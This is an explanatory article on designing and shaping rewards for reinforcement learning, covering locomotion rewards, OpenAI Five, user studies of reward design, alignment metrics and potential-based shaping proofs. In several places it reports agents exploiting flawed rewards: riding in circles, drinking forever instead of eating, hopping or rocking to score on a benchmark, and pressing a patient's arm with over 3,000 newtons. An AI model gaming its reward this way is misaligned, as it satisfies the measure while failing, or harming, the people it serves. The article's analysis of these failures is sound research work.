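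Even a detailed table of reward terms can mislead. Zhong and colleagues describe one locomotion term as a penalty for moving a foot while it is on the ground, but the printed formula is positive and has a weight of +4. As printed, the term would reward the robot for dragging its feet. The formula or the weight is probably missing a minus sign, but a reader would need to check the code to be sure.

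Zhu and colleagues say their regularization terms are those in the lower half of the table. The term for the robot's gait is in the upper half, with the tracking terms, but elsewhere the paper calls it "gait regularization", so readers may be unsure which group it belongs to.

### Penalties with several possible purposes

A reward may penalize torque, the turning force at a joint, for at least three reasons: to steer an untrained robot away from wild movements, to represent the cost of electricity, which the owner cares about, or to protect motors from overheating and wear. The purpose of a penalty on jerky commands is as ambiguous as that of the jerk penalty in driving, and smooth movement also reduces wear on the gears.

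A penalty's formula sometimes suggests its purpose. Ghansah and colleagues divide each leg joint's torque by its maximum and raise the result to the sixth power. The penalty for a single joint is only 0.016 at half the maximum torque, but 0.53 at 90 percent and 1 at the maximum. This looks like a way to keep the motors away from their limits, since a designer who wanted to save electricity would probably also discourage moderate torque.

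In other cases only the designers' explanation can settle the question. Zhong and colleagues use the same formula to penalize power in the legs and in the arm, but they say the leg penalty is meant to encourage efficient walking and the arm penalty to reduce wear and keep movement smooth.

The classification matters less for smaller terms. For ANYmal, a four-legged robot, Sabatini and colleagues list a torque weight of 0.00001. If all 12 joints exerted 20 newton-meters, the penalty would be 12 × 20² × 0.00001 = 0.048, while perfect tracking earns 1.5. A penalty that small mostly affects which gait the robot learns among those that follow the commands about equally well, so it would do little harm if it were only a hint.

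With Zhu and colleagues' training method, a reward term for gait helped the robot achieve the outcome they wanted, although the textbook rule would treat such a term as suspect because it specifies how to walk. The term rewarded a trot on four legs and a particular bouncing rhythm on three. When they removed it, the robot bounced in both cases and kept falling during a test in which it moved its arm and a raised leg along set paths. The experiment does not show that this gait is the best one, or that the robot would still need the term after it had learned to walk.

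Kazemipour and colleagues tested the shaping terms in their reward for a crawling robotic hand. Their "footprint" term pulls each fingertip toward its resting position. Without it, the simulated hand crawled 0.79 centimeters per second slower. The tests did not establish a speed benefit from two other terms, one that encourages the hand to lift its fingers and one that encourages it to swing them in the commanded direction. The researchers kept the direction term in the published reward because they had already trained the policies for the real hand with it.

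### Weights that change during training

Some reward functions for walking introduce penalties gradually, as Knox and colleagues suggested for collisions. Zhu and colleagues raise their penalties from zero over the first 10,000 training steps, and Bohlinger and Peters also increase theirs gradually, using a coefficient c.

Increasing a penalty during training makes sense when the penalty is part of the intended objective, because training then ends on that objective. If the penalty is only meant to guide learning, the same schedule makes it strongest late in training, when the robot should need the least guidance.

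In the hand's reward, the weight on the finger-lifting term changes in the opposite direction. It is 6.25 for the first 750 of 8,000 rounds of training, then gradually falls to 0.625. One would expect a training aid to fade like this, although a tenth of the original weight remains at the end. None of the schedules in these six papers removes all the guidance before training finishes, though some experiments have tested doing so.

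Changing weights during training can also change the task itself. Kazemipour and colleagues give no reward for following the commanded turning rate until the hand has begun to crawl, so the early task is simpler and the hand does not have to learn stepping and turning at once. Zhong and colleagues train their robot to walk before they activate the arm. They then cut the weight on following the commanded speed from 1.0 to 0.7 and double the penalty for departing from the desired posture, because the robot now has to balance walking against reaching. The early objective therefore sets a different tradeoff from the later one.

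With such schedules, a learning curve can move even if the robot's behavior does not change. Under Bohlinger and Peters' reward, a robot that tracks perfectly while leaning by 0.3 radians earns 3.00 per step when c is 0 but 2.20 once c reaches 1, assuming no other penalties. Someone who saw only the total might think the robot had become worse at walking.

### Rewards inherited from simulators

Researchers often start from a reward that someone else wrote. Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's widely used robot simulator, includes ready-made walking tasks and rewards. Sabatini and colleagues used these rewards unchanged to test whether soft actor-critic, a learning algorithm that reuses past experience, could match PPO. This was a good choice because nobody could attribute the results to a reward tailored to soft actor-critic.

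It also meant that the total reward became the measure of success, so every inherited shaping term counted toward the score. The researchers found that on some tasks, notably with the G1 humanoid, a high reward did not always correspond to natural movement. This happened even though the G1 reward has 18 terms, including penalties for moving the hips, arms, fingers and torso away from their default positions. The researchers suggest that the reward may need revision.

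Very different robots can be trained with the same reward weights. Sabatini and colleagues' reward for ANYmal has nine weights, seven of which also appear in the final reward for Kazemipour and colleagues' 818-gram crawling hand. The seven cover following the commanded velocity and turning rate, vertical motion, rocking, abrupt commands, joint acceleration and unwanted contact. Both teams used Isaac Lab, so the shared weights probably come from the simulator's defaults. Zhong and colleagues used an older NVIDIA simulator and gave joint acceleration the same weight, 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

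A reward weight reused on a different robot does not set the same tradeoff. Fingers and legs accelerate differently, and the hand's reward also requires much more precise tracking of its lower speeds. These weights may well reflect decisions made for a much larger machine rather than considered judgments about how a hand should crawl.

Some inherited terms need adapting before they make sense. ANYmal's standard reward for flat ground penalizes a tilted body, but the hand's palm is tilted even at rest, so Kazemipour and colleagues redefined "level" when they tried that reward on the hand. To make the comparison fair, they also tested 24 random sets of weights and trained the best three further. With the winning set, the hand was still 0.65 centimeters per second slower than with their own reward, and it put more weight on its fingernails. That set dropped the penalties for sliding feet and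 unwanted contact, which suggests that a term can be standard in a simulator without being useful for a new robot.

### OpenAI Five

Games usually have a much clearer base reward than walking, because the rules define who wins. OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, still learned from a heavily shaped reward. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's base. A match lasts tens of minutes, so a reward for winning alone gives little information about which of thousands of earlier actions helped.

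*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a reward that covers winning as well as gold, experience, health, deaths and destroyed buildings. Winning has a weight of 5 and each unit of gold has a weight of 0.006. Before further adjustments, collecting about 833 gold therefore gives a hero as much reward as winning, and a hero can do that in a few minutes.

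The designers subtracted the opposing team's average reward from this sum so that the two sides could not both profit by peacefully collecting gold. They also reduced the rewards as a match went on, because heroes collect resources much faster late in the game. They say they modeled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but that its guarantees do not apply.

Everyone agrees that the aim is to win, so readers can recognize most of the other terms as shaping and judge the system by its victories. The individual weights are still easy to misread. Killing an enemy hero has a weight of −0.6 because a kill also brings gold and experience, which earned so much reward that the designers offset some of it. A reader who saw only the negative weight could conclude that OpenAI wanted to discourage kills.

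## Studies of people designing rewards

Booth and colleagues studied how people design rewards, a process that published tables of final rewards reveal little about. They surveyed practitioners about the last reward each had designed. Separately, they watched 30 people design a reward for a task simple enough for the researchers to work out which behavior each reward favored. Nearly everyone added shaping that the task did not need, and just over half submitted a reward that favored the wrong behavior in some versions of the task.

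### How practitioners say they work

The survey went to people at the AI research divisions of two Fortune 500 companies and at two American universities, and 24 who had designed a reward in the past year completed it. Of these, 22 (92%) had refined their latest reward by trial and error, and 15 said they had shaped it. Every driving team that described its process to Knox and colleagues had also used trial and error.

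Their other answers help explain how designers mix hints with goals. When asked how they wrote the first version of the reward, 15 said they took one that someone else had written, 15 relied on intuition about how the agent would learn, 13 used knowledge of how it should behave, and only 10 specified a performance objective (they could choose several answers). Later, 13 changed the reward because the agent had stopped improving and seven changed it to close a loophole, so more of them edited it to help the agent learn than to correct the objective.

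Most participants judged a reward by watching the trained agent. Only six plotted the return under the reward they were changing, although comparing returns is the simplest way to tell a bad reward from a bad learner.

### The Hungry Thirsty task

For the observed study, Booth and colleagues used Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and a few walls. An episode lasts 200 steps. At each step, the agent can move one square, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent is not thirsty, and it relieves hunger for one step. Drinking at the water ends thirst, which then has a 10% chance of returning at each step. The goal is to be hungry for as few steps as possible, so a good agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty and walks back.

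Participants set four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They are listed here in the order hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The base reward is [0, 0, 1, 1], which gives the agent 1 for every step without hunger.

The participants were 29 students, most of them doctoral, and one postdoctoral researcher. All had done research with reinforcement learning or passed a class that covered it in depth. In a one-hour session, each chose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, trained at least three agents while thinking aloud, and submitted the best combination.

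All the available algorithms could learn from the base reward, but 97% of the participants shaped theirs, and they tried an average of 4.1 different rewards. They had some reason to shape, because shaping can speed up learning and the researchers promised a $10 bonus for the ten agents that performed best when retrained. The researchers did not ask them to write a reward that others could read.

### Testing what the rewards favored

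A trained agent can fail because of its learning algorithm, so Booth and colleagues tested the rewards without training an agent. They used value iteration, which computes a nearly optimal policy directly from the rules of the environment. For each submission, they computed one policy from the participant's reward and discount factor and another from the base reward. They then ran both policies for 100 episodes and compared the number of steps without hunger. They considered the reward valid for that placement of food and water if the results matched, and considered it to encode the task if it was valid for all 12 placements.

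Of the 30 rewards, 25 were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were valid when the two were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had submitted a reward that failed to encode the task.

Participants who tested their rewards by trial and error could easily miss this fault. The notebook picked a new layout each time a participant trained an agent, and only four of the 12 placements put food and water in opposite corners. Someone who trained three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing such a layout, so a faulty reward could have worked in every trial.

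### Participant P25's reward

One participant, P25, reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and should earn 1, while being both was worst and should earn −1. P25 also thought it was better to be only hungry than only thirsty. Each judgment sounds sensible, but the best policy under the resulting reward is to stand at the water and drink forever.

| State | Base reward | P25's reward | Difference |
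|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Only hungry | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Only thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | −1.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

The last column is the shaping that P25 in effect added. Anyone who knows the base reward can recover it by subtraction, but P25's four numbers alone are not enough to work it out.

In the hardest layout of the 4 × 4 grid, the food is nine steps from the water. Suppose the agent has just drunk and sets out to eat. It has only a 39% chance of arriving before it gets thirsty, but suppose it is lucky. It can then eat for ten steps on average, and the tenth leaves it thirsty. Without discounting, the round trip earns:

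| Part of the trip | Steps | P25's reward | Base reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food | 9 | 2.70 | 0 |
| Eat until thirsty | 10 | 8.65 | 10 |
| Walk back thirsty | 9 | −9.00 | 0 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Total | 29 | 2.65 | 10 |

If the agent stays at the water and drinks for the same 29 steps, it earns 29 × 0.3 = 8.70 under P25's reward and nothing under the base reward.

Removing the reward for being hungry but not thirsty would not be enough. If that reward were 0 instead of 0.3, drinking forever would earn 0 and the lucky trip would earn −0.35, because the penalties on the walk back outweigh the reward from the whole meal. Another participant, P5, noticed this problem in their own reward and said the penalty for being both hungry and thirsty was too large, since the agent would receive it all the way back to the water.

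### Scoring states one at a time

To find out why so many rewards failed, Booth and colleagues sorted the participants' comments into themes. They found that 83% of participants ranked the states by how good each one seemed and then assigned numbers to match. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time or that the agent might visit some states more often than others.

Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards. A small reward that the agent can collect repeatedly may be worth more than a large one it has to travel for, as in the corridor with a bonus. Knox and Stone had earlier found that people without expertise made a similar mistake when training agents through feedback. Some newer design procedures try to avoid this mistake by having designers start from whole outcomes.

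Scoring states does not always produce a bad reward. About 25 participants scored states and 14 submitted valid rewards, so at least nine did both. Knowing about the problem did not guarantee a good reward either. P23 said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would stay at the water to collect it instead of searching for food. Yet the reward reported for P23, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], gives 0.5 for that state. This reward is valid when food and water are in adjacent corners, but when they are in opposite corners, the walk is long enough that the agent earns more by staying at the water.

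The notebook's format may also have contributed to the habit. Designers had to enter one number per state, so ranking the states was a natural way to begin. A designer who writes "1 for each meal" is thinking about events and might make this mistake less often.

### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

A reward can also fit its task but work well only with the algorithm its designer used, which Booth and colleagues call *reward overfitting*. A reward is overfit if it does better than some alternative reward with the algorithm and settings used to tune it, but worse than that alternative across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

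To look for overfitting, they retrained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using three standard algorithms with fixed settings. They called a submitted reward overfit if another of that person's rewards clearly beat it with at least one of the three algorithms. By this test, 15 of the 22 participants who could be assessed (68%) had overfit. For example, P20 tried a reward that produced about 28 steps without hunger per episode with the DDQN algorithm, then submitted one that produced 0.2.

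The 68% figure is probably too high. Only four extra steps without hunger in a 200-step episode counted as a clear win. The test also did not account for which algorithm each participant had chosen, so it could not distinguish a reward tuned to that algorithm from one that was simply worse. When Booth and colleagues averaged the results over the three algorithms instead, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfit.

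Their large computational experiment is better evidence. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards using Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. They repeated this with different discount factors and different learning rates, which control how far each new experience shifts the estimates. They also tested 107 of the participants' own rewards with Q-learning and three algorithms that use neural networks: DDQN, A2C and PPO. They scored each reward by the number of steps the agent spent without hunger throughout training, so the score reflected both how fast the agent learned and how well it performed by the end.

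They then ranked the rewards under each setting and compared the rankings using *Kendall's tau*, which measures how often two rankings put a pair of rewards in the same order. It is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair, −1 if they agree on none and 0 if they agree on half.

| Settings compared | Rewards | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
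| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |

Even the highest tau, 0.25, means that PPO and A2C ranked only about 62% of pairs in the same order. Chance explains some of the disagreement, because each score is an average of just ten runs and noise pulls tau toward zero. But the largest differences were real. For example, the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] produced roughly 47 steps without hunger per episode with a discount factor of 0.8 and six with 0.99, and the gap persisted in 1,000 further runs.

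Rewards close to the base reward transferred better than most across algorithms and hyperparameters. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best of the 5,196 rewards was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which doesn't depend on thirst. Since every episode has the same length, it ranks policies exactly as the base reward does. In the follow-up runs, it also did at least as well at discount factors of 0.8 and 0.5 as the rewards that had been best at those values, but it fell well behind when the learning rate rose to 0.25. For PPO and A2C, the base reward was the best of the 107 rewards, so the participants' shaping hurt performance with those two algorithms.

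### Comparing algorithms fairly

Overfitting makes it risky to compare algorithms on a tuned reward. Suppose a team spends a month adjusting a reward until PPO learns well, then finds that a new algorithm learns more slowly on the same reward. The new algorithm may be worse, or the team may have fitted the reward to PPO. The same doubt applies when researchers remove one component of an algorithm to test whether that component helps, because they probably tuned the reward with it in place.

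Sabatini, Li and Hutter compared PPO with soft actor-critic on ready-made simulator rewards. If the designers of those rewards tuned them with PPO, the comparison would have favored PPO.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one to state the problem and one as a setting of the learning algorithm. Each team could then tune its own training reward, and everyone would judge the resulting policies by the reward that states the problem. This is separate shaping, and here it makes comparisons fairer as well as keeping the objective readable. A team that spent longer on tuning would still have an advantage, so researchers would also need to report how much tuning they did.

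### What one small gridworld can show

Hungry Thirsty is useful because it is simple enough for researchers to compute the best policy for each reward and count exactly how many rewards were wrong. They could not do this in a similar study of driving. The task is also easier than reward design usually is, because the goal is easy to measure, there are only four numbers to choose, and the participants received a full description of the rules. Still, 16 of 30 trained people got it wrong, which is good evidence that the mistake is easy to make.

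The percentage is not a reliable estimate for other settings. With 30 participants, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 36% to 70%. The participants were mostly students and had an hour, while a professional team might spend months on a reward and test it in many more situations. But such a team usually has many more terms to balance and no simple measure of success. The study also doesn't compare students with experienced engineers, so it can't show whether experience helps.

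The overfitting results also depend on the task. Booth and colleagues tested only one environment, and rankings might agree more closely in an environment where most reasonable rewards lead to the same behavior. Still, the computation shows that severe overfitting can happen, even when a reward has no terms for location and so leaves little room for shaping.

### Checking a reward against human rankings

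If designers find it hard to foresee what a reward favors, a tool could check for them. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A trajectory is a record of one run, with the states the agent passed through and the actions it took. A person who knows the task ranks a set of trajectories from best to worst. The reward and discount factor also rank them, by return. The coefficient is Kendall's tau between the two rankings, adjusted for ties:

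coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

One example is a driving reward that gives a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward ranks this gamble above staying parked, but most people would prefer to stay parked. The four cases form six pairs, and the two rankings agree on the other five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67.

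That score looks respectable even though the one disagreement is over whether to drive with a one-in-ten chance of crashing, because the coefficient counts disagreements without weighing how much they matter. It also depends on which trajectories the person ranks, so it cannot detect a fault that appears in none of them.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners in Hungry Thirsty. The participants did not write rewards. In each round they saw two ready-made ones, many taken from Booth and colleagues' data, and chose the one that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. The researchers had generated that ranking from the task metric. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on the chosen reward performed better. Everyone worked under three conditions:

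| Information given | Correct choices | Reported workload, from 1 to 7 | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 65% | 3.19 | 661 |
| Rewards and coefficient | 93% | 1.96 | 334 |
| Rewards, coefficient and a plot of both rankings | 95% | 1.83 | 393 |

The improvements in accuracy and workload were statistically significant, but the time savings were not. The times also exclude ranking the trajectories, which somebody has to do before anyone can use the tool.

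The result for the rewards alone is more surprising, since random guessing would be right half the time. One participant said it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". Yet in all 12 pairs, the better reward gave the lower number for being hungry but not thirsty, and 11 of the 12 worse rewards gave a positive number for that state, the same mistake P25 made. Practitioners often failed to spot this mistake in other people's rewards.

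The improvement with the coefficient is less surprising, because participants could do well by picking the reward with the higher score, even if they didn't understand why it was better. The experiment shows that the score was a good guide in this task, but not whether it helps people write better rewards.

### Tuning a lunar lander

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners with master's degrees or doctorates to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must land between two flags. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of video clips and chosen the better landing in each. Participants reviewed 15 of these pairs, then adjusted the weights while a display showed the return that their reward gave each clip. Six of them also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.

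Agents trained on the rewards those six people designed landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups are so small that the size of the difference is very uncertain. The 20% average had a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is possible among five people only if one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did.

Most of the practitioners working without the coefficient failed on a second task, despite their degrees and their experience with reinforcement learning. Unlike in ordinary trial and error, however, they could not train an agent to test their weights. The task was still hard with the coefficient. Participants who had it changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it, and their rewards did worse than the simulator's default, which produced a successful landing every time.

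The researchers also had a program fit the weights directly to the 148 choices. Its rewards led to landings on the pad 70% of the time, about the same as the aided participants achieved by hand.

### One reward for each environment

Many of Booth and colleagues' participants wrote a reward that worked in some layouts and failed in others. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) had already suggested treating a designed reward as evidence of what its designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. On this view, P23's reward is useful evidence of what P23 wants for adjacent corners but only weak evidence for opposite ones.

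Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, turned this idea into a method. The designer writes a separate reward for each environment instead of looking for one that suits every environment. A program then estimates which single underlying reward would best explain all the rewards the designer wrote.

One method has people design a separate reward for each environment and then combines the rewards into one. It was tested with 30 online workers in a gridworld and 60 in a simulation of a robot arm that had to avoid a person and a vase. Participants moved sliders to set the reward weights until the robot followed a path they had been shown. On average, designing separate rewards took 51% less time than designing one reward for all the environments. In new environments, the combined reward also lost 70% less of the achievable true reward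 than the single reward did.

These participants were not practitioners. They had no reason to add shaping, because a planning program computed the robot's path directly from the reward and there was no slow learning to speed up. They still struggled to find weights that suited several environments at once, so removing the shaping from a reward would not remove this difficulty.

The advantage also depended on the environments. In a follow-up, it largely disappeared when every environment contained all five types of terrain, because participants then had to balance all the weights in each one.

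### Language models as reward designers

Researchers now often have a language model run the trial-and-error loop. The model reads a description of the task, writes several rewards as code, trains a policy on each, keeps the best and revises it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that such rewards typically far outperform those written by people, and compares six of these methods on the same tasks. In one round of a button-pressing task, a model wrote eight rewards that all ran without errors, but the policies trained on them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

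The models' revisions resemble the tuning that people do. Most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. The paper suggests that this is why extra rounds bring less and less improvement.

A model can test many more rewards than a person, but it still needs a reliable measure of success. Two of the researchers watched clips of the trained policies and judged whether each did its task as they expected. On a set of tasks for simulated humanoids, nine of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. Two simple scripts earned about as much by hopping backward or rocking in place, so the benchmark's reward was itself flawed.

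An odd gait may not matter if someone only wants the robot to cross a room. But one policy for scratching a patient's itch, which also scored well on its benchmark, at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

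## When shaping provably preserves the best policy

Participants in Booth and colleagues' study often failed to foresee which behavior their rewards would favor. Designers can add one kind of shaping without having to predict its effect on the best policies. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that shaping leaves those policies unchanged if it rewards changes in a quantity called *potential*. The result applies in any environment and with any base reward, even if the designer chooses the potential badly, provided a few easily missed conditions hold.

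According to Bahrpeyma, a well-known failure prompted this work. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point and collected reward on part of every lap.

### Rewarding changes in potential

The designer gives each state s a number, its potential Φ(s), which reflects how promising the state seems. Whenever the learner moves from s to a new state s′, it receives:

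shaping reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potentials are like heights on a hillside. The learner earns reward for climbing and pays for going back down.

In the corridor example, where γ is 0.9 and reaching G earns 1, a bonus of 0.3 for entering B made the learner shuttle between A and B forever. Suppose the designer replaces the bonus with potentials of 0.5 for A, 0.8 for B and 0 for G.

| Move | Calculation | Shaping reward |
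|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 | 0.22 |
| B to A | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.8 | −0.35 |
| B to G | 0.9 × 0 − 0.8 | −0.80 |

The learner still gets an early reward for moving to B, but stepping back now costs more than it gained. Adding up the discounted shaping rewards gives, for the direct path and for a path with one loop:

0.22 − 0.9 × 0.80 = −0.50

0.22 − 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.81 × 0.22 − 0.729 × 0.80 = −0.50

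The sum is exactly −0.5 both times, so the loop gains nothing. Shuttling forever also collects −0.5.

| Policy | Base return | Shaping sum | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to G | 0.90 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| Back to A once, then to G | 0.73 | −0.50 | 0.23 |
| Between A and B forever | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Shaping also preserves the best policy if we add a door from A straight to G. Taking the door earns 1 under the base reward and 0.5 after shaping, which is still 0.1 more than the route through B.

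### Why the sum is always the same

Call the states of an episode s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, up to the last state, s_N. The discounted shaping rewards add up to:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens to Φ(s₂), Φ(s₃) and every other potential along the way. Mathematicians call this a *telescoping sum*, because it collapses like a folding telescope. Only the two ends are left:

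shaping sum = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode ends in a state with a potential of 0, the first term is zero. If the episode never ends, γᴺ shrinks toward zero and the term vanishes, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within some limit. Either way, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the learner started. For every policy, therefore:

shaped return = base return − Φ(s₀)

Randomness in the environment doesn't change this result, because the equation holds for every path the learner might take and therefore for the average over those paths.

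Since every policy loses the same amount, shaping preserves the whole ranking of policies. Near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal, as Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the theorem. This matters in practice because training rarely finds the best policy.

Klassen's slides also prove the theorem one decision at a time. An action's *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. It obeys the *Bellman equation*:

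Q(s, a) = expected value of [reward + γ × highest Q-value in s′]

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the original task's Bellman equation, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the brackets, gives the Bellman equation for the shaped task, with Q(s, a) − Φ(s) as the new Q-value. Shaping subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from the Q-value of every action in state s, so the best action doesn't change.

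### Why other shaping has no such guarantee

The second half of the theorem is that any shaping without this form will change the best policy in some environment with some base reward. Potential-based shaping is therefore both necessary and sufficient to guarantee that the best policy is preserved when the designer assumes nothing about the base reward or the *transitions*, the rules that determine which state follows each action. Bahrpeyma adds that the second half covers only shaping that depends on the current move, and that multiplying the entire reward by a positive number also preserves the best policy.

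Other shaping can still be safe in one task but change the best policy in another. In the original corridor, a bonus of 0.1 for entering B left the best policy alone. The same bonus changes the best policy if G is worth only 0.5 and there is a door from A to G. Without the bonus, the door earns 0.5 and the route through B earns 0.45. The bonus raises the route through B to 0.55, so it now beats the door.

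A designer who knows the transition probabilities can look for other forms of shaping that preserve the best policy. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) notes that shaping does not alter the policy if the expected shaping reward is the same for every action in every state, at least in tasks that never end. But arranging this requires the exact transition probabilities, which the designer often doesn't have. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) works out the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

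Some newer methods avoid the restriction by tracking the whole episode. Bahrpeyma describes one called Generalized Reward Matching, which allows any bonus if later deductions cancel it, after discounting, before the episode ends. In the corridor, a learner that received 0.3 for entering B might receive a deduction of 0.3 / 0.9, or about 0.33, one step later. The discounted total of the bonus and deduction would then be zero for every policy.

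### Potentials at the end of an episode

The proof requires the final term, γᴺΦ(s_N), to disappear. In a task with several possible endings, the learner's actions determine which one it reaches, so a nonzero potential at an ending acts as an extra reward for reaching it.

Grześ gives an example in which a learner starts in a state with a potential of 0 and can reach either of two endings in one step. The first ending gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With γ at 0.9, the shaped reward is 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 109 for the first and 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 for the second, so the learner chooses the second. The same happens for any γ above about 0.1.

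The same problem can arise with only one terminal state. If G had a potential of −2, an agent that walked straight to it would earn 0.9 − 0.5 − 1.62 = −1.22, while one that shuttled forever would still earn −0.5. Grześ shows that potentials at terminal states can also create new stable outcomes in tasks with several learners. In his example, two agents can finish with a payoff of 10, 9 or −10, and a large potential on the worst terminal state gives both a reason to go there.

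The remedy is to give every state that ends an episode a potential of zero. The learner in the corridor then loses 0.8 on the step that reaches the goal, but this only cancels what it received earlier for getting close.

Skipping the shaping reward on the last step removes the penalty but can change which policy is best. Grześ proposed skipping it in 2010 and later explained why this does not work. In the corridor with a door and G worth 1, skipping it would leave the door with a return of 1 but raise the return of the route through B to 0.22 + 0.9 = 1.12, so the worse route would have the higher return.

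If training stops a run after a fixed number of steps, the state where it stops must also have a potential of zero for that run, although it can keep its usual potential when the learner only passes through. If its potential weren't set to zero, a learner in a corridor with a three-step limit that went from A to B, back to A and to B again would keep 0.9³ × 0.8 = 0.58 just for being at B when time ran out.

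Recent papers still overlook the final term. In *PhysEDA*, Yang (2026) trains a program to place capacitors on a chip. As Yang describes the method, the sum of the shaping rewards includes the potential of the finished layout, so the shaping favors layouts with a high potential. Yang argues that the shaping cannot change the best policy because the sum depends only on the endpoints, but the program chooses the last endpoint, which is the finished layout.

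Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, use a language model's progress scores as potentials. They check the theorem on a three-state task much like the corridor, in which the best policy earns 0.9. One test gives every state a potential of 1, which should lower the return to −0.1, but they report 0.71. The extra 0.81 is the final state's discounted potential, 0.9² × 1. The best policy stayed the same in all four tests, but by the same calculation, a potential of −2 in the final state and 0 elsewhere would have made never finishing the better policy.

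### Mismatched discounts and changing potentials

The γ in the shaping reward must be the learner's discount factor, as *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) specifies. In the course slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) notes that people sometimes leave γ out and reward the plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This is correct only if the learner does not discount.

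In the corridor, the plain difference adds 0.3 to the reward for entering B and subtracts 0.3 for stepping back. The subtraction comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.27, and every loop yields a small positive return. With the original potentials, going straight to G still has the higher return. If the potentials were three times as large, moving back and forth forever would return 0.47 and going straight would return −0.36.

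Designers may also want to revise the potentials during training, for example as the learner's own estimates improve. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended the theorem to this case. If Φₜ is the potential in force at time t, the shaping reward is:

shaping reward = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

When the learner leaves a state, the shaping reward must subtract the potential that state had when the learner entered it. Suppose the learner enters state B when B's potential is 0.8, and the designer raises that potential to 1 before the next move. The next shaping reward must still subtract 0.8, or the terms for entering and leaving B will not cancel.

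This is harder to get right in algorithms that store past moves and learn from them repeatedly. Bahrpeyma warns that the proof fails if a program updates a stored move's arrival potential but not its departure potential. Recomputing both with the latest potentials makes the shaping valid at that moment, but the learner then faces a series of slightly different tasks.

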